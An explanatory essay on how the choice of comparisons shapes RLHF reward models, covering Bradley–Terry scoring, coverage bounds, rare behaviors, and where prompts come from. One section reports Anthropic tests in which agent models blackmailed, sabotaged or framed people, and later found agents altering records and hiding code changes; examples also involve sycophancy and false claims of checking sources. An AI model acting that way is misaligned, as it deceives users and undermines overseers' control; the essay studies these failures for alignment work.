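# Who chooses which AI behaviors people judge, and how that choice shapes what models learn

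## How human judgments become a reward model

Companies that build AI assistants begin by training a language model to predict text. The resulting model is fluent and knowledgeable, but it may continue a question with similar text instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the later training stages that turn such a model into an assistant. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook on the method, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers and use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

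People can compare only a tiny share of the answers an assistant will ever give. The reward model scores the rest by generalizing from the few that people compared. A person or program has to pick those few, and the choice affects what the assistant learns.

### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A says that the letter is nearly ready, but that its second paragraph repeats the first and the company's name is misspelled. Answer B calls the letter excellent and wishes the user luck. An annotator (anyone who judges answers for training, whether paid, volunteering or using the product) reads both and marks A as better. The user's message (the prompt), the two answers and the annotator's mark make up one comparison.

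Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out, a person may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate. The price is that developers need some way to get from marks back to scores. They usually take it from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modeling. It makes the chance that A beats B depend on the difference between their scores:

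$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.22, or 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

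Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because only the difference matters. Zhao shows that one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. A high score therefore means only that an answer is predicted to beat others to the same prompt, not that it is good. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

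Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the marks that annotators actually gave as probable as possible. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the rejected one, the quantity to minimize is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

In the cover letter example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator marked A, as the scores predicted, and 1.70 if the annotator marked B.

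This loss is an average over the comparisons somebody selected, so each kind of behavior is weighted by its share of those comparisons. If fewer comparisons test frankness than warmth, frankness counts for less, even if nobody decided that it should. A behavior that no comparison tests has a weight of zero, but the reward model will still score it when it appears.

Suppose a deliberately crude reward model can register only which of two answers is warmer. Of 100 comparisons, 90 come from casual chat, where annotators prefer the warmer answer, and 10 come from requests for criticism, where they prefer the cooler one. The best fit predicts that the warmer answer wins 90% of the time, so it adds a bonus of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, for warmth in every conversation, including the one about the cover letter. With 50 comparisons of each kind, the bonus would be zero, even though the annotators'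 preferences were the same. Real reward models are usually language models with a small extra layer that outputs a number, and they can learn that warmth suits chat better than criticism. But they would have only those ten comparisons to learn about criticism from, and according to the RLHF Book, developers most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

### From scores to a trained assistant

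Engineers call the model under training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. In the last step of RLHF the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers don't let this run freely. They maximize the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step:

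$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Zhao derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference policy was equally likely to give answers A and B, the 1.5-point difference makes A about 4.5 times as likely as B when $\beta$ is 1, and 20 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.5. Nobody can list all possible answers, so algorithms only approximate this solution.

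The penalty exists partly because the comparisons are limited. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which developers trained the reward model. Farther away, a high score may be a mistake, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find such mistakes. Training pushes the policy toward the learned objective, which is the ranking of behaviors that the reward model implies. This ranking can differ from what any annotator would endorse.

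Some developers skip the separate reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy's own answer probabilities to fit the comparisons. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the same selected material, so it depends just as much on how that material was chosen.

### Five choices about what people see

Evaluation sampling is the process of choosing which prompts and answers people judge, how to pair the answers, which comparisons to keep, and who judges them.

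The prompts determine which topics come up. They can come from ordinary use. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI's contractors review whole conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Developers can also request prompts. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* (Outlook Business) reports that OpenAI and its data supplier Handshake AI asked contractors for actual work files, along with the request that led to each, and preferred complex, time-consuming jobs. Such a preference brings in more long office tasks and fewer quick questions.

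The answers mostly come from the policy. Lambert explains that developers want on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the current version of the policy or a closely related model, because models tend to answer differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kinds of answers it was trained on. The policy therefore influences its own training, since annotators never see an answer it doesn't generate unless developers add answers from older versions, human writers, or a model they have set up to misbehave.

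How answers are paired then determines which differences the reward model can learn. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusal and miss subtle ones about truthfulness. When the answers are very similar, judgments become noisy and expensive. Lambert gives an example from using ChatGPT, which offered two answers with almost the same content and asked for a preference. When several answers to one prompt have ratings, a simple method is to pair the top answer with a random lower one, but this never compares the second-best answer with the third.

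Developers also throw away some comparisons. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers data weekly, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Other filters remove comparisons on which annotators disagree, which cleans up the data but also removes many contested questions.

Professional workforces produce most of the judgment data for the most popular models. Whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers is an open question, which Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. The job applicant in the example might well prefer answer B.

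The table shows who usually makes each choice. A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to provoke harmful or faulty behavior so that somebody can judge and correct it. "Website" means a forum or similar site whose posts and votes developers reuse.

| Choice | Who usually holds it | Who else may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users, who write them, and the developer, who picks among them | Data vendors and their annotators; red teams; websites |
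| Answers | The policy, which generates them, with settings from the developer | People who post on websites; writers hired by a vendor |
| Pairing | The developer | Websites, through what they display together |
| Which comparisons to keep | The developer | The data vendor, through its quality checks |
| Who judges | The data vendor, which recruits annotators to the developer's instructions | Users who click on a rating; voters on websites; red team members |

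### Faults of selection and faults of judgment

Comparisons can mislead a reward model through faults of selection or faults of judgment, which need different remedies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) separates the two in its notation. A query, consisting of a prompt and two answers, is drawn from a distribution that the data-collection policy determines, and a person then labels it. Selection faults are in the distribution of queries, while judgment faults are in the labels, for instance because the annotator overlooked something relevant. If a perfectly honest and careful annotator labeled exactly the same queries, only the selection faults would remain.

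Faulty judgments are common enough to matter. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without a real preference, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording makes salient. Annotators also interpret the criteria differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so the second could consistently and sincerely choose answer B in the cover letter example. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in an analysis of two existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These ratings were of value-laden material, and the researchers accept that people probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Removing annotators is also a decision about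 which judgments to keep, so the same result shows how much filtering can change the ratings.

Now suppose that every response the developer samples from the policy praises the cover letter. The annotator sees two compliments, one vague and one specific. They may notice the misspelled company name and wish that either response had mentioned it, but they can only choose between the two, so they choose the specific compliment. Their label is correct, and the reward model learns from it that specific praise is better than vague praise, but not how praise compares with a useful correction. Having more annotators compare the same responses would only measure the same preference more precisely.

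Richer feedback helps less than one might hope because training can discard the extra detail. Lambert shows an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which annotators could add notes and grade their preference on an eight-point scale. Anthropic reduced the grade to a simple better-or-worse mark to train the reward model. The standard loss cannot use an annotator's remark that both answers missed the point. This creates a blind spot, a kind of behavior that the reward model scores without enough relevant judgments to learn from.

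### What people still judge in 2026

The largest companies still use human judgment. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, partly to make it less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

AI models now do much of the writing and judging, largely because they cost less than people. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. AI-written text has mostly replaced human writing in the example answers used in the first training step. For preferences, academic studies often find that AI judges do about as well as people, but leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive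 advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but systematically biased. Some pipelines therefore send the hard cases to people and most of the work to AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

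Developers may not need a judge when a program can check the answer. They can automatically pair a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one, or a response that follows an instruction like "start each sentence with the letter g" with one that doesn't. Somebody still has to choose the problems, and the program checks only what it was written to check.

Another approach gives an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. This approach often still depends on human comparisons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, rewards the model that writes the rubrics when an AI judge using them favors the answer that the preference data marks as better. A poor selection of comparisons would then produce poor rubrics.

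In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of how training data for an AI judge is selected. They gathered about 109,000 comparisons from four existing collections, had a large model judge each one, and kept only those where its verdict matched the original label. They trained their judge on 50,000 of these. For a second round, they had the judge attempt each remaining comparison eight times and drew 5,000 from those it got right two to six times. The aim was to train on cases near the edge of the judge's ability, which is a sensible use of computing time. But this second filter also drops every comparison that the judge got wrong seven or eight times. Some of those probably have bad labels, but the others are cases where the judge is reliably mistaken.

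## Deciding what the judgments must cover

Before anyone collects comparisons, the developer has to decide which kinds of answers the reward model must score accurately. The reward model is easiest to test on the kind of material people judge, but it will be used to score answers from a policy that training has already begun to change. The prompts may have changed as well. If a company collects judgments of chat answers in spring and uses them to train a coding agent in autumn, it needs a reward model that accurately scores the work of coding agents.

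The target for the judgments is the prompts the assistant will receive in use and the answers it will give after training. Coverage is how well the judged material represents this target. Developers can't observe the future answers, but they can make informed guesses from earlier models, planned products and the kinds of answers that score well. For an assistant that reviews cover letters, the target might include letters in Portuguese, users who argue with the criticism, and false claims by the assistant that it looked up the employer, even if the current model rarely makes them.

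### How a small error becomes a large one

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how much damage a mismatch between the judged material and the material in use can do. Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ and answer $y$ in the judged material, and $q(x,y)$ their probability in use after training. Let the reward model's error, $e(x,y)$, be its score minus the answer's true value, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer needs to control the average error under $q$ but has judgments only from $p$.

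One can rewrite the average under $q$ as a weighted average under $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathbb{E}_p[w\,e], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

An answer that becomes ten times as common after training gets a weight of ten. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = 1 + \chi^2(q\,\|\,p)$$

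The last factor in the inequality is the root-mean-square error on judged material. The coverage factor before it contains the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the policy's behavior exactly matches the judged material, the divergence is zero and the coverage factor is 1. The factor grows as the policy moves toward answers that were rare among those judged.

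Imagine that 1% of the judged answers falsely claim to have checked the cover letter against the employer's website, and that after training half of all answers do. The weight is 0.50/0.01 = 50 for these answers and 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505, for the rest. The coverage factor is then

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 50^2 + 0.99 \times 0.505^2} = \sqrt{25.25} \approx 5$$

An error of 0.1 on judged material can therefore become an error of 0.5 after training. For example, a reward model might give every false claim a 1.0 when it deserves a 0, but score all other answers perfectly. If false claims make up 1% of the judged material, the root-mean-square error there is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 1^2} = 0.1$. If they make up half the answers after training, the average error is 0.5. A test on more material of the original kind would have shown excellent results, since 99% of the scores would have been exactly right.

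The scoring error can itself cause the jump from 1% to 50%. If honest answers correctly score 0.5 and false claims wrongly score 1.0, the $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from the previous section raises the false claims from 1% to about half when $\beta$ is 0.11. Such errors are unlikely to cancel out, because training favors whatever the reward model overrates.

The bound is only an upper limit, and many policies will do better. Developers cannot calculate its error term, because comparisons don't reveal an answer's true value. The factor is also infinite if the trained policy can give an answer that had no chance of being in the judged material, a case that Tang and colleagues exclude by assumption. The bound is therefore more useful for working out which changes are dangerous than for producing a number.

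Tang and colleagues separate changes in prompts from changes in answers by showing that the coverage factor is at most the product of a factor for each. If programming requests make up 5% of judged prompts but 40% of actual use, the prompt factor is about 1.9. With an answer factor of 5, the coverage factor could reach 9.5. Judging more programming prompts would reduce the prompt factor, and judging answers closer to what the trained policy gives would reduce the answer factor. The theory supports collecting both kinds of judgments, but it doesn't determine how many of each a developer needs.

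### What fixed comparisons can support

DPO and similar methods are offline, meaning they learn only from a fixed set of comparisons. Reinforcement learning with a reward model is online, because the policy keeps generating new answers. Both can start from the same human judgments, and researchers at first treated them as equivalent in theory. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that offline and online methods need different coverage from their data.

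DPO is certain to reach the best policy only under global coverage, which means that no possible policy makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The reference policy also produces the judged answers. This condition is very strict. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less. Another policy could give that answer every time, so $C$ must be at least $10^{500}$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues had already concluded in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that existing methods needed uniform coverage of all prompts and answers, and that this was extremely hard to achieve.

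In an example adapted from the proof by Song and colleagues, the reference policy gives two equally good answers, A and B, half the time each. It never gives a third answer, C, so nobody judges C. DPO could lower A and B to 45% each and give the remaining 10% to C. With $\beta$ set to 1, the scores implied by the new probabilities of A and B would be off by only about 0.1, but one conversation in ten would get an answer that no annotator has seen and that could be arbitrarily bad. The model would fit the comparisons equally well if A and B fell to 1% each and C rose to 98%, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair.

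Online training fixes this particular problem. The algorithm calculates the drift penalty on the answers the policy is currently giving, so it penalizes C as soon as C appears. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits, which developers can ensure by clipping them, the policy remains within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The judged material then has to cover only policies within that distance. Online training adds no new human judgments, since the same reward model scores every new answer. If that model overrates something the reference policy occasionally says, online training can still amplify it.

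Song and colleagues also tested a compromise that keeps the DPO loss but adds a drift penalty on new, unjudged answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49. Both methods used the same human comparisons, so the result supports the diagnosis, although ordinary online reinforcement learning still had a higher win rate.

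"Less coverage" can still mean a lot of coverage. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it can stay small while a rare answer becomes far more common. In the cover letter example, it is only 1.6, although false claims became 50 times as likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point formally, stating that a KL limit determines which policies need coverage but does not guarantee that the ratio of probabilities stays bounded.

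Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, then showed that offline training does not need such broad coverage. They changed one line of DPO to add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, the quantity inside the coverage factor above. That divergence is about 24 in the cover letter example, so the same move incurs a much larger penalty. The modified method needs only single-policy coverage. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) defines this as a guarantee that the algorithm does at least as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The negative result of Song and colleagues therefore applies to DPO and similar methods, but not to every method that uses fixed data. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this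 guarantee for preferences in general.

A cautious algorithm can't supply missing examples, however. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), in a simplified version of the problem, the data must cover the best policy, and covering it is also sufficient. If every judged answer flatters the applicant, a cautious algorithm will keep the assistant close to flattery. The developer needs examples of the behavior they want, and with a less cautious method they also need examples of the bad behavior that training might produce.

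More recent theory treats coverage as changing during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze training in which each updated policy supplies the next batch of answers for judgment. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with fixed data and to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with refreshed data. For an error of 0.01, these are 10,000 and 4.6, each multiplied by the same coverage term. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Even then, the first batch has to exceed a size that depends on coverage, so poor initial coverage still requires a larger first batch.

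### Behaviors too rare to appear

A behavior can matter a great deal and never reach an annotator. Take one that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 answers, such as telling a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If annotators judge 40,000 answers drawn at random, the expected number of cases is 0.4, and the probability of seeing none is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{40{,}000} \approx e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

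There is a 67% chance that the collection the reward model learns from contains no examples of the behavior. Yet an assistant that gives 100 million answers a day will show the behavior about 1,000 times a day. That volume is plausible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions every day.

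Collecting more answers improves the odds only slowly. A developer would need about 300,000 random answers for a 95% chance of at least one case, or 150,000 comparisons if each contains two new answers. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, those comparisons would cost at least $150,000 and might yield only one example. The developer would need 10 million answers to expect a hundred examples. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used two existing collections of about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. If their answers were random draws from this assistant, the smaller collection would have a 21% chance of containing no cases, and the larger would be expected to contain about 17.

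Training can also raise the rate above 1 in 100,000. A reward model trained without relevant examples might score the dangerous advice 0.5 higher than a normal answer, perhaps because the advice sounds confident and caring. With a $\beta$ of 0.11, ideal optimization would then make the advice about 94 times as common, or roughly 1 in 1,000 answers. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, it would make up 18% of all answers. The larger increase is probably safer, because somebody would notice it before release.

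Random sampling is a reasonable way to learn about common behavior, but it takes a very large number of samples to learn about rare behavior. So developers have to decide in advance which rare behaviors are harmful enough to search for deliberately, for example with red teams.

### How far generalization fills the gaps

These calculations may underestimate large language models. The figure of $10^{500}$ assumes that every wording must be learned separately, but a good model recognizes when two paraphrases mean the same thing. Kim and colleagues instead measure coverage through the features a model uses to represent answers, and the coverage required by that measure can be much smaller than the ratio of probabilities suggests. If models generalize well enough, a modest set of varied judgments might suffice.

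Some evidence supports the objection. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model agreed with the correct label 72.3% of the time on familiar prompts and answers, and that this fell only to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages. The survey also reports that the rewards implied by DPO transfer less well than those of a separate reward model, with accuracy falling by up to 7% on answers from a different policy. But averages like these can hide a narrow fault, because a reward model that was wrong about every false claim in the cover letter example would lose very little accuracy.

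Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that what examples teach matters more than how closely they resemble the test. The researchers used tests in which a model acting as an agent can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behavior in very similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers then matched this improvement with just 3 million tokens of ordinary chat in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These chats looked much less like the tests, yet the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

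These experiments mostly used example answers rather than comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. The same work also contains good evidence for the other side. Nearly all the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was chat without tool use, which was enough when people mainly used the models for chat but not when they used them as agents. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail, because in situations the training data didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including science fiction about AI.

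They also report that selecting good transcripts for training by the reward model's scores gave worse results than using a language model as a judge. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in these situations. A simple change to the data helped somewhat. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing chat prompts, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though it never needed the tools.

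Reward models generalize to many cases that people never judged, but human judgments don't fully determine how. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, starting from two different language models, Llama and Gemma. They then had the reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with the Gemma versions, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. With 77,000 comparisons, this difference shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

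Asking for one-word answers is an artificial test that covers only a small part of what people value. But when Christian and colleagues compared the underlying language models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the difference between the two families generally grew with size, which suggests that size alone will not solve the problem. A larger model may generalize more capably from the same judgments and still generalize toward values that no annotator expressed.

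Researchers at Anthropic trained models on different specifications of how they should behave, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Afterward, each model expressed the values in its own specification, even on politics and art. In a more realistic test, once a model had been trained on a specification, further training on simple one-turn conversations was enough to improve its behavior in complex agent tasks. Training on a specification first can therefore reduce how many situations the later examples need to cover. A developer also can't tell from those examples alone how the model will behave in other situations.

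The judgments should therefore cover kinds of situations, along with the considerations that should decide each one. A developer can skip many variations in wording, but should be slow to assume that judgments carry over from conversation to action, or from familiar uses to new ones. The list of situations also needs regular revision. After the progress on the blackmail tests, researchers at Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated deployments and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

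## Prompts written by users and annotators

Once a developer knows which situations the judgments should cover, they can take prompts from real conversations, pay annotators to write them, or randomly assign annotators prompts from a pool.

Real conversations are the best evidence of what people want from an assistant. They contain typing errors, missing context and uses that no developer would have thought to list, and these appear about as often as the assistant will encounter them until its users or features change. But most of the conversations are about common things, and users did not write them for strangers to read.

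Annotators can write prompts that are missing from user data. A developer can ask them to write 500 requests for help with Portuguese cover letters, or prompts for a product that has no users yet, without reading anyone's private messages. But annotators write what they imagine users would ask, and an annotator who requests feedback on a cover letter isn't applying for a job.

Researchers can randomly assign people prompts written by either users or annotators. People's interests then no longer determine which prompts they judge, which matters a great deal when people with different interests also prefer different answers. However, many of them will judge answers to questions they would never have asked.

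### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used prompts from both contractors and customers for InstructGPT. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3 models, so contractors had to write the first ones. They made up some tasks and based others on what customers had said they wanted when applying for access to the API, the interface through which businesses and programmers use OpenAI's models. Once an early version of InstructGPT was running, OpenAI collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the API.

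Customers supplied about 27,000 of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model. OpenAI notified Playground users that it might train on their prompts, and used no prompts from customers' finished products. It removed near-duplicates and personal information, and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. That limit stopped any one company with a repetitive task from dominating the data, but the prompts no longer reflected how often customers made each kind of request.

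Contractors judged the answers, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. OpenAI told them to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. This probably prevented many unreliable judgments, but it also removed requests for which the best answer may be a clarifying question.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these customers didn't represent all users of language models, let alone everyone affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward those employees' networks.

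### Reading real conversations in 2026

OpenAI now has far more conversations to draw on. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. In Project Lily, the review program that Cox uncovered in September 2026, contractors still judge other people's prompts, but they see more of the context. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. This may help a reviewer work out what the user wanted, but it also gives the user less privacy.

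Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the prompt and look for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrases. ChatGPT may say it found some information, but must not claim to be a chef or to know what an experience feels like. The reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. One called the work "very rote" and said the rules keep changing and often conflict.

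Reviewers on Project Lily don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and they work separately from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. So even when the prompts come from real conversations, reviewers may not judge everything important in them. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could get a good rating for its tone if the mistake wasn't obvious. Other teams may well check such answers, but if they check different conversations, OpenAI will have judgments of tone on one set of prompts and judgments of accuracy or safety on another. The public reports don't show how far the sets overlap, or how OpenAI uses the reviewers' ratings in training.

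Other companies have people read real conversations. Constantin reports that Anthropic's human review covers users who opt in through a setting. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, Google has reviewers check a subset of Gemini chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta used contractors to assess its assistant.

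### Whose conversations are missing

Many conversations never reach the pool from which companies choose, in some cases because users opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user objects, and that it leaves out Temporary Chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company asks users to choose whether to allow training, and leaves out incognito chats even for those who do. It may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. Both companies may also train on a conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if the user's settings would otherwise keep it out.

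What people lose by opting out can affect who opts out. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* says that Gemini users who opt out also lose their long-term chat history, while ChatGPT users can opt out and keep using it much as before. The writer disliked having Google staff review the chats but kept the setting on to preserve the history. So privacy-minded people who rely on old conversations are more likely to stay in Google's pool than in OpenAI's.

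Business accounts are a larger and more systematic gap. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on anything from ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu, for Healthcare or for Teachers, or from the API, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. InstructGPT was trained largely on prompts from API customers, who now have to opt in before OpenAI trains on their data. Without business accounts, the training data probably lacks much of the professional work that companies buy AI systems to do, which may be one reason OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work files.

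Privacy filters remove parts of the remaining conversations. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but Constantin notes OpenAI's warning that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there is little context. Anthropic also filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Filtering protects users, but it can also hide information reviewers need. If a filter masked the company's name in the cover letter from the first section, reviewers couldn't tell that the applicant had misspelled it.

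People who don't use the assistant contribute no prompts. Some have never had access, some tried it and found it useless, and some object to it. Others are affected by its answers without writing to it, such as an employer who receives a cover letter it helped write.

How much this matters depends on how much the missing conversations differ from the rest. Suppose that 30% of conversations are missing, and that reviewers would prefer the franker of two answers in 80% of them but in only 50% of those the company can use. The figure for all conversations would be 59%, so the company's 50% would be 9 points too low. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give opt-out rates in their policies, and no measurement of how the missing conversations differ appears to have been published. The differences may be trivial, but nobody outside the companies can check.

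The pool of prompts can also change quickly. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over human review of chats. If such publicity leads people with sensitive questions to opt out, OpenAI will have fewer of those questions to judge, even if as many people still ask them.

### When the same people ask and judge

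Having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers creates a different problem, confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both what people judge and how they judge it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical expertise. Experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, which lead to complex answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. The reward model is then trained on many comparisons in which people preferred the answer with more jargon, with no record of who those people were.

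Suppose that experts are 10% of users but write 80% of the questions about drug interactions. Given a technical answer and a plain one, experts prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If people judge answers to their own questions, the technical answer wins

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

of the comparisons. If the developer gives the same questions to randomly chosen users, it wins

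$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 36\%.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first figure puts the technical answer about 1.3 points ahead and the second puts it about 0.6 points behind. No one's preferences have changed. In general, with $c$ for the kind of person and $p_c(x)$ for the chance that such a person prefers the technical answer to prompt $x$, the two calculations are

$$\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,p_c(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_c P(c)\,p_c(x).$$

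The first weights people by how often they ask the question, and the second by their share of all users.

Whether 36% or 78% is the right figure to use depends on who will be asking. If the same mix of people keeps asking about drug interactions, 78% correctly predicts what they will prefer, and a developer who wants to satisfy them should use it. That prediction becomes unreliable if the mix changes, for example because a pharmacy chain adds the assistant to its website and patients start asking. The reward model may also reward jargon in answers to other medical questions, where most of the people asking are not experts.

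Excluding business accounts could even reverse the bias. If many doctors use ChatGPT for Healthcare at work, a large share of expert questions never enters OpenAI's pool. The remaining medical conversations would come more often from patients, and a reward model trained on their preferences might undervalue the precise terms doctors need.

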